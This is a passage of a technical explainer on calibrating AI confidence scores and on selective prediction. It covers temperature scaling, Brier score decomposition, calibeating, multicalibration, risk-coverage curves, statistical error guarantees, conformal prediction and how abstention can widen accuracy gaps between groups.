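Guo and colleagues found that many image classifiers in 2017 were overconfident. One 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, while a much older five-layer design had an ECE of 4.9. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident, but the added confidence is not justified on new images.

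The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number:

1. The developer collects a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training, and records the model's logits for each case.
2. The developer picks a temperature *T*, divides every logit by it and applies softmax again.
3. For each case, the developer takes the negative logarithm of the new probability of the correct answer. The average over all cases, called cross-entropy, is high when the model gives a correct answer very little probability.
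4. The developer repeats this with other temperatures, keeps the one with the lowest average and uses it for all new cases.

In the earlier multiple-choice example, the logits 4, 2, 1 and 1 gave option A a probability of 81%. A temperature of 2 halves the logits, which lowers A to 55% and raises B from 11% to 20% and the other two from 4% to 12% each. A is still the most probable option, so the model's answer and accuracy don't change. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

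Temperature scaling relies on a suitable calibration set. If the model makes no mistakes on the set, the best temperature is zero, which turns every confidence into 100%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, note that this can easily happen when the set is small, and that one safeguard is to rule out temperatures below 1. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a temperature fitted to one dataset also works poorly on others. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot that answers all kinds of questions than for a classifier that does one task.

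A single temperature also can't correct every pattern of error. If we treat each of C's scores as a two-way probability of right or wrong, the best temperature is about 2.2, which turns 99% into 89% and 92% into 76%. C is actually right 95% and 65% of the time in those two halves, so it would become underconfident in the first and stay overconfident in the second.

### The Brier score and its three parts

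Calibration error does not measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For an answer marked 95%, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

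For system A, each of the 800 correct answers adds 0.04 and each of the 200 wrong ones adds 0.64. The total is 160, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.16. B scores 0.1375 and C about 0.175. To see why, it helps to split the score into three terms, as Hebling Vieira (2026) does in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

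Group *k* contains the *n_k* answers with confidence *p_k*, and *a_k* is the share of them that are correct. The share correct across all groups is *a*. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so it is the same for any signal attached to the same answers.

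| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1375 |
| C | 0.03725 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.17475 |

B and C have the same resolution because they split the answers into the same two halves. C scores worse than A, which doesn't sort its answers at all, because C's penalty for miscalibration is larger than its gain from sorting. Nearly all of that penalty comes from the half C marks 92%. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general rule that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, since otherwise it would be better to state the overall average every time.

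A developer can easily fix C by replacing 99% with 95% and 92% with 65%, which reduces the reliability term to zero and turns C into B. Using the single temperature of 2.2 instead would achieve most of this improvement, with a score of 0.145. No similar adjustment would improve A, because its scores are all the same.

Recalibration can also do harm. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined an experiment on seven image classifiers in which histogram binning had achieved very low calibration error. This method sorts a network's scores for each category into bins and replaces every score with the observed frequency in its bin. On CIFAR-100, it cut the reliability term by more than 90%, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 78% to 48%, because scores that had been different became equal and no longer distinguished well between categories. Changing C's two scores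 is harmless because the two halves still have different scores. Resin got better results by fitting a smooth curve that never decreases, which left accuracy almost unchanged.

Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence groups but ignores whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes. A signal that gave 0% to every correct answer and 100% to every wrong one would have the highest possible resolution and an AUROC of 0. Its reliability term would be 1, the worst possible, so its overall Brier score would still be poor.

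### Calibration without knowledge

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that constant scores like system A's are perfectly calibrated if they equal the base rate, the overall share of correct answers. Someone can produce them without reading the questions. If system B reported 80% for every answer, its scores would be the same as A's, so a calibrated report can hide distinctions its source can make, whether by accident or to persuade.

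Someone who always states the base rate has to know it. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. In their game, an opponent called Nature chooses a sequence of events, such as rainy and dry days, and tries to make the forecaster's record look bad. The forecaster knows nothing about how Nature chooses.

Nature can beat any forecaster who follows a fixed rule, because it can work out each forecast in advance. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple winning strategy, which is to make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, whatever the rule.

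The forecaster wins by choosing partly at random. Suppose it forecasts in steps of 10% and keeps a tally for each forecast. It has forecast 40% on 20 days, and it rained on 11 of them, 3 more than the forecast implies. It has also forecast 50% on 20 days, and it rained on 7 of them, 3 fewer than the forecast implies. Today it tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. Nature may know the odds of the toss but must choose the weather before seeing the result.

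If it rains, a forecast of 40% adds 0.6 to the surplus, while a forecast of 50% subtracts 0.5 from the deficit. If it stays dry, 40% subtracts 0.4 from the surplus and 50% adds 0.5 to the deficit. Either way, the expected gain and loss almost cancel, and they cancel more closely when the steps between forecasts are smaller. When the surplus and deficit are unequal, the forecaster adjusts the odds of choosing each forecast to compensate. It can always find either a forecast with a balanced tally or a neighbouring pair like this one, because a forecast of 0% can never have a deficit of rain and a forecast of 100% can never have a surplus. In the long run, the forecaster can match its stated probabilities to the observed frequencies as closely as desired.

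This forecaster never looks at the sky. It only corrects the past record, which Foster and Hart call "backcasting". Developers do not usually produce confidence scores this way, so the theorem is no reason to suspect that a calibrated chatbot uses this method. But it does mean that a calibrated record alone is not evidence of knowledge about the events. For language models, a more realistic worry is calibration that comes from matching the base rate. The small Qwen models' verbal confidence, for example, looked calibrated mainly because it stayed near their overall success rate.

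Calibration is still useful. Foster and Hart give the example of a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city and hears a forecast of rain. If forecasts everywhere are calibrated, the traveller can follow a personal rule, such as taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, without studying the local forecaster's habits. They also describe a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than its miscalibrated sales forecasts suggested. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped doing this.

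### Calibeating

Calibration is so easy to achieve that identifying expertise requires another measure. Foster and Hart (2022) argue for the Brier score in *Calibeating*. They divide it into the calibration score (the reliability term above) and the refinement score (uncertainty minus resolution). The refinement score measures how much outcomes vary among cases with the same forecast.

In their example, it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The difference is entirely in refinement, because the first forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones and the second gives them all the same probability.

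Forecasters could improve their calibration score by switching to the coin-tossing method, but they would throw away what they know about the weather. They can instead replace each day's intended forecast with the share of rainy days among the earlier days that had the same intended forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days for which a forecaster intended to say 70%, the forecaster now says 40%. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, whatever the weather does. They call it calibeating, because anyone who keeps such a record can beat a miscalibrated forecaster. An observer could calibeat system C by announcing about 95% whenever C reports 99% and about 65% whenever C reports 92%, and would end up with B's score of 0.1375.

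This bookkeeping does not change refinement. To improve refinement, a forecaster has to use information about the cases to sort them into groups whose outcome frequencies differ. But refinement also depends on how predictable the cases are. If rain were as random as a fair coin toss, no forecaster could get a long-run Brier score below 0.25. A Brier score is therefore weak evidence of expertise unless other forecasters have been scored on the same cases.

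Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, ask whether offering a contract, rather than scoring forecasts, could attract experts and put off charlatans. If experts differ only in what they already believe, it can't, because any contract that all of them would accept is also acceptable to a charlatan. The result changes if expertise means being able to find things out. In one contract, the forecaster receives a fixed payment, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. An expert who can run a pilot study might reduce the chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8. With a large enough penalty, every expert will then find the contract worth accepting. Some charlatans will refuse it, depending on their beliefs, but no contract puts off all of them.

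### Calibration within groups

A signal can be calibrated overall and still be inaccurate for an identifiable kind of question. System B assigns 95% confidence to 500 answers, and 475 of them are correct. Suppose 100 of these answers concern tax law, and only 80 of those are correct. The other 400 include 395 correct answers, which keeps the overall rate at 95%. The stated confidence is accurate for the whole set but 15 points too high for tax questions.

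Multicalibration rules this out for a chosen list of groups, which may overlap. It requires the stated confidence to match the share of correct answers, within a small tolerance, at every confidence level in every group. A developer searches the labelled data for a group and a confidence level where the two differ, changes those confidence scores to the observed share, and searches again. In the example, the developer lowers the tax answers to 80%, then finds that the scores for the remaining 400 answers are now too low and raises them to 98.75%. The Brier score falls from 0.1375 to 0.1353 and then to 0.1347. The search has to end because each correction of a sizeable mismatch lowers the Brier score by at least some minimum amount, and the Brier score can't go below zero.

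This eases the reference-class problem but does not remove it. Suppose that 60 of B's 500 answers concern laws that changed in the past year, and 42 of these are correct. Forty of the 60 are also among the tax answers, and 24 of these are correct. A question about a recent change in tax law then belongs to four groups with different accuracies:

| Group, among answers marked 95% | Answers | Correct |
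|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 95% |
| Tax law | 100 | 80% |
| Recently changed laws | 60 | 70% |
| Recently changed tax laws | 40 | 60% |

The narrower the group, the fewer past answers there are for estimating its accuracy. With 24 correct answers out of 40, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. If the developer narrows the group further, to one country or one kind of tax, only three or four answers may be left. Someone has to decide how narrow the group should be, because the data alone don't determine it. Multicalibration also covers only groups that the developer has listed and can recognise in advance, so it can't cover the group of B's wrong answers.

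### Telling chance from ignorance with pairs of answers

Even a score that is calibrated in every listed group can reflect either randomness in the outcome or the model's ignorance. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, in which case no prediction could be better. Or there may be two kinds of coin, with opposite biases, that the model can't tell apart. Heads comes up half the time in both situations, so the model is calibrated in both, and no record with only one toss of each coin can distinguish them.

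A model may correctly predict a 50% chance of heads on the first toss both for a mix of biased coins and for a set of fair ones, but its predictions for a second toss of the same coin should differ. Suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If the first toss lands heads, the model should suspect a coin of the first kind, and its predicted chance of heads on the second toss should rise from 50% to 82%. If every coin is fair, the first toss gives no information about the second, and the prediction should stay at 50%.

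Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. They collect two independent responses to each input, for example labels from two people for the same ambiguous image, and train the model to predict the first response and then the second with the first in view. They compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour: someone who already knows the material gains nothing by looking. The amount of copying gives a measure of ignorance,

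$$V = p_1\,(p_2 - p_1)$$

where *p₁* is the model's probability for a response and *p₂* is its probability for the same response once it has seen that response given. For the biased coins, V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Its square root is 0.4, which is exactly how far each coin's true chance of heads lies from 50%. For fair coins V is zero. The team proves that this works for any model whose predictions of pairs are calibrated.

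The method needs two independent responses to each question, and they can't both be samples from the model itself. Most training data has only one response per question. If two experts learned the same mistake from the same textbook, they will give the same wrong answer, and the model will learn to predict it without needing to copy the first response. In the team's experiments, the method outperformed several existing measures of ignorance on images that people had found ambiguous. Its language tests used synthetic text, so they don't show how well it would work for an ordinary chatbot.

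*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) sets a stricter test for systems that combine several predictions. Suppose five models each give one answer a 70% chance of being right, while their estimates for another answer range from 50% to 90% and average 70%. Ordinary calibration may pool the two cases, so a system could pass even if the unanimous answers were right 80% of the time and the disputed ones 60%. Hoarau's epistemic calibration requires both kinds of answer to be right 70% of the time. If a system passes this test, knowing how much its models disagree doesn't help predict whether an answer is right once the average is known.

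### Errors in the labels

All these measures compare answers with labels, and some labels are wrong. Of the 500 answers that B marks 95%, 25 disagree with their labels, so the measured error rate is 5%. Suppose that 5% of the 500 labels, also 25, are wrong. Suppose too, for simplicity, that each question has only two possible answers, so an answer that disagrees with a wrong label must be right.

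Let *k* be the number of wrong labels on questions that B answered correctly. These *k* answers count as errors although they are right. The other 25 − *k* recorded errors are real. B also gave the wrong answer on the remaining 25 − *k* questions with wrong labels, but there it matches the label, so the record counts those answers as correct. The true number of errors is therefore

$$(25 - k) + (25 - k) = 50 - 2k$$

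If *k* is 25, B made no errors. If *k* is 0, it made 50, and its true error rate is 10%. The measured rate of 5% is compatible with any true rate in between, and a larger test set with the same share of wrong labels would not narrow that range.

What the measured 5% implies about B's true error rate depends on how the label errors came about. If they are random slips, unrelated to B's own errors, even a system that is always right would have an expected measured error rate of 5%, so a measured 5% points to a true rate near zero. If B learned from the same faulty sources that the labellers used, it will tend to repeat their mistakes, and the true rate could be close to 10%. Rechecking only the 25 recorded errors would reveal *k*, the number of answers that B got right and the labels got wrong. To find the shared mistakes when nobody knows how many labels are wrong, someone also has to recheck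 a sample of the 475 answers that agree with their labels.

Wrong labels also distort recalibration. Suppose a system is right on 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence. If the questions have two options and 5% of the labels are randomly wrong, only about 94% of those answers will be marked correct. A developer who trusts the labels will conclude that the system is overconfident and lower its scores to 94%, which makes a calibrated signal worse.

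## Selective prediction: ranking, thresholds and error guarantees

Selective prediction depends more on how a signal ranks answers than on whether its percentages are accurate. A selective classifier answers case *x* if the confidence score *s(x)* is at least τ, the threshold, and otherwise abstains. In this notation, its coverage and selective risk are:

$$\text{coverage} = P(s(x) \ge \tau) \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{P(\text{wrong and } s(x) \ge \tau)}{P(s(x) \ge \tau)}$$

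The second formula divides by coverage because only the accepted cases count.

System B from the earlier example gives 500 answers with 95% confidence, of which 25 are wrong, and 500 with 65% confidence, of which 175 are wrong. If it answers everything, its error rate is 20%. With a threshold of 90%, it gives only the 500 answers with 95% confidence, so coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 5%. The threshold holds back 175 wrong answers, but also 325 right ones, which someone has to check or do without.

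### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold. System B has only two scores and so only two points, but it can reach other levels of coverage by accepting a random subset of the answers that share a score. Up to 50% coverage, it accepts only answers marked 95%, and the curve is flat at 5%. Beyond that, it must add answers marked 65%, and risk rises to 15% at 75% coverage and 20% at full coverage. System A gives every answer the same score, so its curve is flat at 20%.

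*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) explains two common ways to choose a point on the curve. One is to set a limit on risk and answer as many cases as possible within it. The other is to set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. A hospital whose radiologists can read only 300 of every 1,000 scans has to use the second, because the model must answer at least 70% of them.

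A model that has learned to write "I don't know" has no threshold to adjust, so it produces a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares such models with threshold methods at the same coverage. Otherwise, a model could look more reliable just because it answers fewer questions.

Many ways of recalibrating a signal leave its curve exactly as it was. Suppose a developer replaces every score *s* with *f(s)*, where *f* is strictly increasing, so the higher of two scores always stays higher. Then

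$$s(x) \ge \tau \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(s(x)) \ge f(\tau)$$

The new scores with threshold *f(τ)* select the same answers as the old scores with threshold τ, so coverage, risk and the curve are unchanged. For example, System C assigns 99% to the better half of B's answers and 92% to the other half. Any threshold between the two selects the same 500 answers as before, with the same 25 errors.

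Recalibration does change which answers pass a given threshold. Someone who picks 90% because it sounds safe gets only the better half of B's answers but all of C's, a fifth of which are wrong. Calibration therefore matters to people who take confidence scores at face value when choosing a threshold, while people who use checked answers to choose one can do equally well with either system.

### How far a real curve falls short

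Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective classifiers with an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If the model has accuracy *a*, the oracle's selective risk at coverage *c* is

$$\text{risk}(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \le a \\ 1 - a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

Systems A, B and C are all right 80% of the time. An oracle could answer 80% of their cases without error, while B's risk at that coverage is about 16%. At 90% coverage, the oracle's risk would be 11%. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between a system's risk-coverage curve and the oracle's the selective classification gap. The area of this gap across all levels of coverage is 0.18 for A and 0.07 for B and C. Subtracting the oracle's curve matters because an accurate model has a low curve even if its confidence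 signal is useless.

They trace the gap to five sources:

| Source | How it widens the gap | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the labels | Some cases have no predictable answer, so even the best possible model gets some of them wrong | Repeated or cleaner labels |
| Limits of the model | The model gives wrong answers where a better model would be right | A larger model, or training on a better model's outputs |
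| Ranking error | The score puts some likely errors above answers that are more likely to be right | Scores that use more information, such as agreement among several models |
| Small samples | The measured threshold and error rate differ from the true ones by chance | More labelled cases |
| Shift and implementation | Training stops short of the best solution, or the cases in use differ from those in training | Better training, or adaptation to the new cases |

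Rabanser and Papernot's theorem shows that the measured gap at any coverage is at most the sum of five terms, one for each source. They acknowledge that the terms overlap, because a larger model often also ranks its answers better, so the sum is more useful as a checklist than as an exact account.

The printed formula for the second term also doesn't match its description. Suppose every case has a 30% chance of being positive and the model calls all of them positive. At 30% coverage, the oracle makes no errors and the model is wrong on 70% of the cases it answers. The gap is 70 points, but the printed terms for noise, model limits and ranking add up to only 30. The theorem holds if the second term instead measures the accuracy the model loses by not giving the likelier answer, which is 40 points in this example.

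The experiments do not depend on that formula. One of them compared four confidence signals on CIFAR-100. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes a version of the same study, gives the figures for a small network and for an 18-layer one called ResNet-18:

| Signal | Small network: gap | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap | ResNet-18: calibration error |
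|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.086 | 14.2 points | 0.033 | 5.2 points |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.8 points | 0.033 | 4.5 points |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 11.6 points | 0.028 | 3.4 points |
| Average of five networks | 0.065 | 1.9 points | 0.026 | 2.6 points |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain images as the network learns, narrowed the small network's gap a little and left most of the calibration error. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap by about a quarter. Averaging can change how the answers are ranked, because the networks disagree more on some images than on others. It can also change the answers themselves, so better ranking may not fully explain the improvement.

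Temperature scaling can change the order in which a model ranks cases by confidence when there are three or more options. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two cases with logits of −2, −3, −3 and 0, −0.1, −3. At a temperature of 1, the model is more confident in the first case (58% to 51%). At a temperature of 3, it is more confident in the second (43% to 41%). They argue that such swaps are very rare because they need finely tuned logits. This argument is not enough to show that swaps are rare, because two cases change places whenever their confidence scores cross an odd number of times between the old temperature and the new one. However, the measured effect on the gap was tiny.

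A smaller test on language models showed a similar pattern. With Gemma 3 4B answering multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling lowered calibration error without narrowing the gap, while averaging five fine-tuned copies reduced both. On MMLU, the larger 12-billion-parameter version also had a smaller gap, with an area of 0.082 compared with 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version.

For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter that Rabanser and Papernot class as noisiest. They attribute this difference to noise in the labels. But they sorted the questions by how much people and models agreed on the answers, and people and models may also disagree on questions that are merely hard.

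A developer can look for ranking error by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the confidence score leaves out available information. On CIFAR-100, a second model predicted mistakes much better than the highest softmax probability, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly improved on the average of five networks. Even when a second model can't improve on the score, chance in the outcomes can leave a large gap between the score's ranking and a perfect one.

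Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods of producing the score on 44 datasets of images and tables and found that none was clearly best. Most of the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

### How many checked answers a guarantee takes

A risk-coverage curve drawn from checked answers describes only those answers. The next thousand answers may have a higher error rate at the same threshold, so a guarantee has to allow for the possibility that the checked sample had unusually few errors by chance.

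The simplest case is a threshold that the developer fixes before seeing any labels from the calibration set. Suppose the developer wants to certify that at most 1% of accepted answers are wrong. If the true error rate were above 1%, the chance that *n* accepted answers would all be right is less than 0.99ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% when *n* reaches 299:

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

If 299 accepted calibration answers contain no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is at most 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires 2,995 accepted answers with no errors. Withheld answers don't count toward these totals, so a system with 50% coverage needs about 600 labelled cases to get 299 accepted answers.

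Even a system whose error rate is within the limit can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting 299 answers right in a row. A perfect system has the same 22% chance of passing if the answer key has random errors in 0.5% of cases. The developer can plan to allow one error, but then needs 473 accepted answers.

In general, a developer who finds *k* errors among *n* accepted answers can calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible. This is the rate *b* at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with probability δ, the chance of failure that the developer is willing to accept:

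$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. For B's 25 errors in 500 accepted answers and a δ of 5%, it is 6.9%. B's developer can therefore certify a maximum error rate of 7% but not 5%, even though the measured rate is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler to calculate but gives a looser bound of 10.5%.

### Letting the data choose the threshold

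Developers usually don't know in advance which threshold will let the model answer the most questions while keeping risk within the limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls finding it the central calibration problem. But testing many thresholds on the same data makes it more likely that an unsafe one will look safe by chance. If each of 20 thresholds has a 5% chance of looking safe when it isn't, the chance that at least one does could be far higher than 5%.

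The standard correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%, so the requirement for a 1% error rate rises from 299 answers without an error to 597. The requirement grows slowly as thresholds are added because it depends on the logarithm of δ.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, introduced an influential search method in 2017:

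1. The user chooses a target error rate and a value of δ.
2. The algorithm sorts the calibration cases by confidence and places the threshold in the middle.
3. It calculates the upper bound on the error rate of the accepted cases, using δ divided by the number of steps in the search.
4. If the bound is below the target, it lowers the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step halves the range that is left, so 5,000 cases take 13 steps.

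The paper tested this on an image classifier that was right 93.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of about 5,000 new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 2%, coverage was 85% on CIFAR-10 but only 21% on CIFAR-100, a much harder task.

These test results show that the thresholds worked on new images, but the 1% guarantee is doubtful. The calibration half contained about 31 errors among 3,900 accepted images. The paper reports an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate at 99.9% confidence, but its formula gives about 1.3% for these counts. The proof also treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search picks each new threshold based on how earlier ones performed on the same labels.

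Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, avoid the second problem in the theory behind CIC, their method for language models. The developer lists *K* thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, computes an upper bound on the error rate for each with δ/*K*, and selects the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose bound is within the target. If there are none, CIC reports that the target cannot be met. The probability that CIC returns a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target is at most δ.

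They tested CIC on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten sampled answers as the signal. They divided each question set at random into a calibration half and a test half, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows average results for three models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

| Model | Errors without abstaining | 5% target: errors | 5% target: coverage | 10% target: errors | 10% target: coverage |
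|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66% | 9.2% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39% | 9.0% | 61% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4% | 7.1% | 13% |

The first two models met both targets on average, and the better model could answer many more questions. For Qwen2.5 7B and a 5% target, the Clopper–Pearson bound gave a threshold in all 100 splits of the data, while Hoeffding's gave one in only 11.

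Vicuna 13B had an average error rate of 5.5%, above the 5% target. That average covers only the 14 of 100 divisions in which CIC found a threshold for the model. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, CIC found a threshold for Vicuna 7B in only one division, where the error rate was 5.7%.

Such results are compatible with the guarantee, because the failure rate it limits is calculated over all calibration sets, including those that yield no threshold. Suppose a model is wrong 6% of the time at every threshold, so that none can meet a 5% error target. If CIC returns a threshold by chance for 4% of calibration sets, its failure rate is 4%, which is below a δ of 5%, even though every threshold it returns misses the target. An occasional success is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe when most attempts to certify it fail.

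The experiments also departed from the theorem. Dong and Shinnou tried every calibration score as a threshold without dividing δ among them, reasoning that the error rate changes almost steadily as the threshold moves. Fixed-sequence testing allows this shortcut only if the search stops at the first threshold that fails, but their published algorithm continues and keeps the last one that passes. The results are good evidence that the method works on these question sets, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the thresholds they chose.

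Choosing the highest-coverage threshold that passes a method's test can break its error guarantee. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined a related method called LEC in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. With a target error rate of 20%, LEC keeps a running total, subtracting 0.2 for each accepted answer that is right and adding 0.8 for each that is wrong. It then uses the threshold with the highest coverage at which the total is −1 or lower. The total rises and falls as coverage increases, so LEC can choose a threshold where the total is low by chance. The team constructed an example with 25 calibration cases in which the exact error rate is 20.8%, above the target.

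LEC also aims at a weaker guarantee than CIC. It is meant to keep the error rate within the target on average over all possible calibration sets. If half of those sets led to thresholds with 10% errors and the other half to thresholds with 30%, at equal coverage, the average would meet a 20% target. But a developer who calibrates once would have a 50% chance of getting a threshold with 30% errors. CIC's guarantee would rule out such a high chance, because it limits how often the method returns a threshold that exceeds the target error rate.

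Wang and colleagues repair LEC by starting the search at a cautious threshold certified on separate data and limiting how far it can go beyond that threshold. The repair reduces coverage considerably. With a target error rate of 20% on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 32B answered 78% of the questions and got 7.8% of those wrong. Under the original rule, it answered nearly all the questions and got 16% of those wrong, which was also within the target.

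### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. Instead of giving one answer or abstaining, the system returns a set of possible answers, which is usually larger when the model is less sure. In the common "split" version, the developer takes each calibration case and scores how badly the correct answer fits the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it. With *n* calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the cut-off is the *k*-th lowest score, where

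$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and a miss rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. For each new case, the system returns every answer that scores no higher than this.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. The correct answer to the new case also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. Suppose the 99 calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order they could have arrived in is equally likely. Then, ignoring ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains the correct answer.

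The argument works for any model, though a poor model tends to produce large prediction sets. It requires exchangeability, which fails when the cases in use differ systematically from the calibration cases.

The 90% rate is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. For any one calibration set of 99 cases, the long-run rate will usually be a few points above or below 90%.

The guarantee also doesn't carry over to the cases someone would most like to accept. Suppose a system returns 1,000 sets of answers, of which 900 include the correct answer and 400 contain only one answer. A hospital might act on those 400 directly and send the rest to a doctor. But all 100 sets that miss the correct answer could be among the 400, which would make their error rate 25%. For this reason, Dong and Shinnou designed CIC to control the error rate among accepted answers.

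### Groups that abstention leaves behind

An average can also hide differences between groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups even while it improves overall accuracy. For example, suppose a model is right in 90% of 900 cases from a large group and 60% of 100 cases from a small one. With a threshold, it answers 600 cases from the large group and gets 97% right, and it answers 40 from the small group and gets 55% right. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to about 94%, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 to 42 percentage points.

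| | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy of accepted answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 90% | 97% | 67% |
| Small group | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| Everyone | 87% | 94% | 64% |

Overall accuracy rises by 7 points, while the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 42. The small group gets fewer answers, and those answers are less reliable than before. This can happen if the model relies on a clue that works well for the large group but is misleading for the small one, because its wrong answers about the small group may then get high scores. The study calls this failure insidious, since someone who looks only at average accuracy will think abstention is working. Abstention could still work well when the model was equally accurate for all groups to begin with.

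An organisation could also use abstention to discriminate deliberately. Rabanser's thesis describes a lender that trains its model to be less confident about a chosen group of applicants while still predicting the right outcome for them, so an audit of accuracy would find nothing wrong. The lender can then send them through a long manual review and blame the model's uncertainty.

An audit of calibration could catch it, because the model would be right about these applicants far more often than its confidence implies. But the auditor's test data must include enough people from the affected group. Rabanser and colleagues also propose that the lender prove cryptographically, without revealing the model, that the audited scores come from the model it actually uses.

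Developers who know which groups matter can certify each one separately if they have enough data. Certifying a 1% error rate for one group requires 299 accepted answers with no errors. Certifying ten groups at once means dividing δ by ten, which raises the requirement to 528 per group, or 5,280 in all. A small group may never have 528 accepted answers.

### From the average to one answer

Ideally, a guarantee would hold for each individual case instead of a group. For example, a method might guarantee, with 95% confidence, that it accepts an answer only if the model is wrong at most 1% of the time on similar questions, however narrowly anyone defines "similar". Without further assumptions, no system that answers a useful share of questions can meet such a guarantee.

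For any question, we can imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that the model is always wrong on questions almost identical to it. The range of these questions is so narrow that the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them. The calibration data then look the same in both worlds, so the method must treat the question the same way in both. To keep its guarantee in the second world, the method has to abstain on this question for at least 95% of possible calibration sets, so it has to abstain about that often in our world too. The same argument applies to every other question, so the method answers almost nothing.

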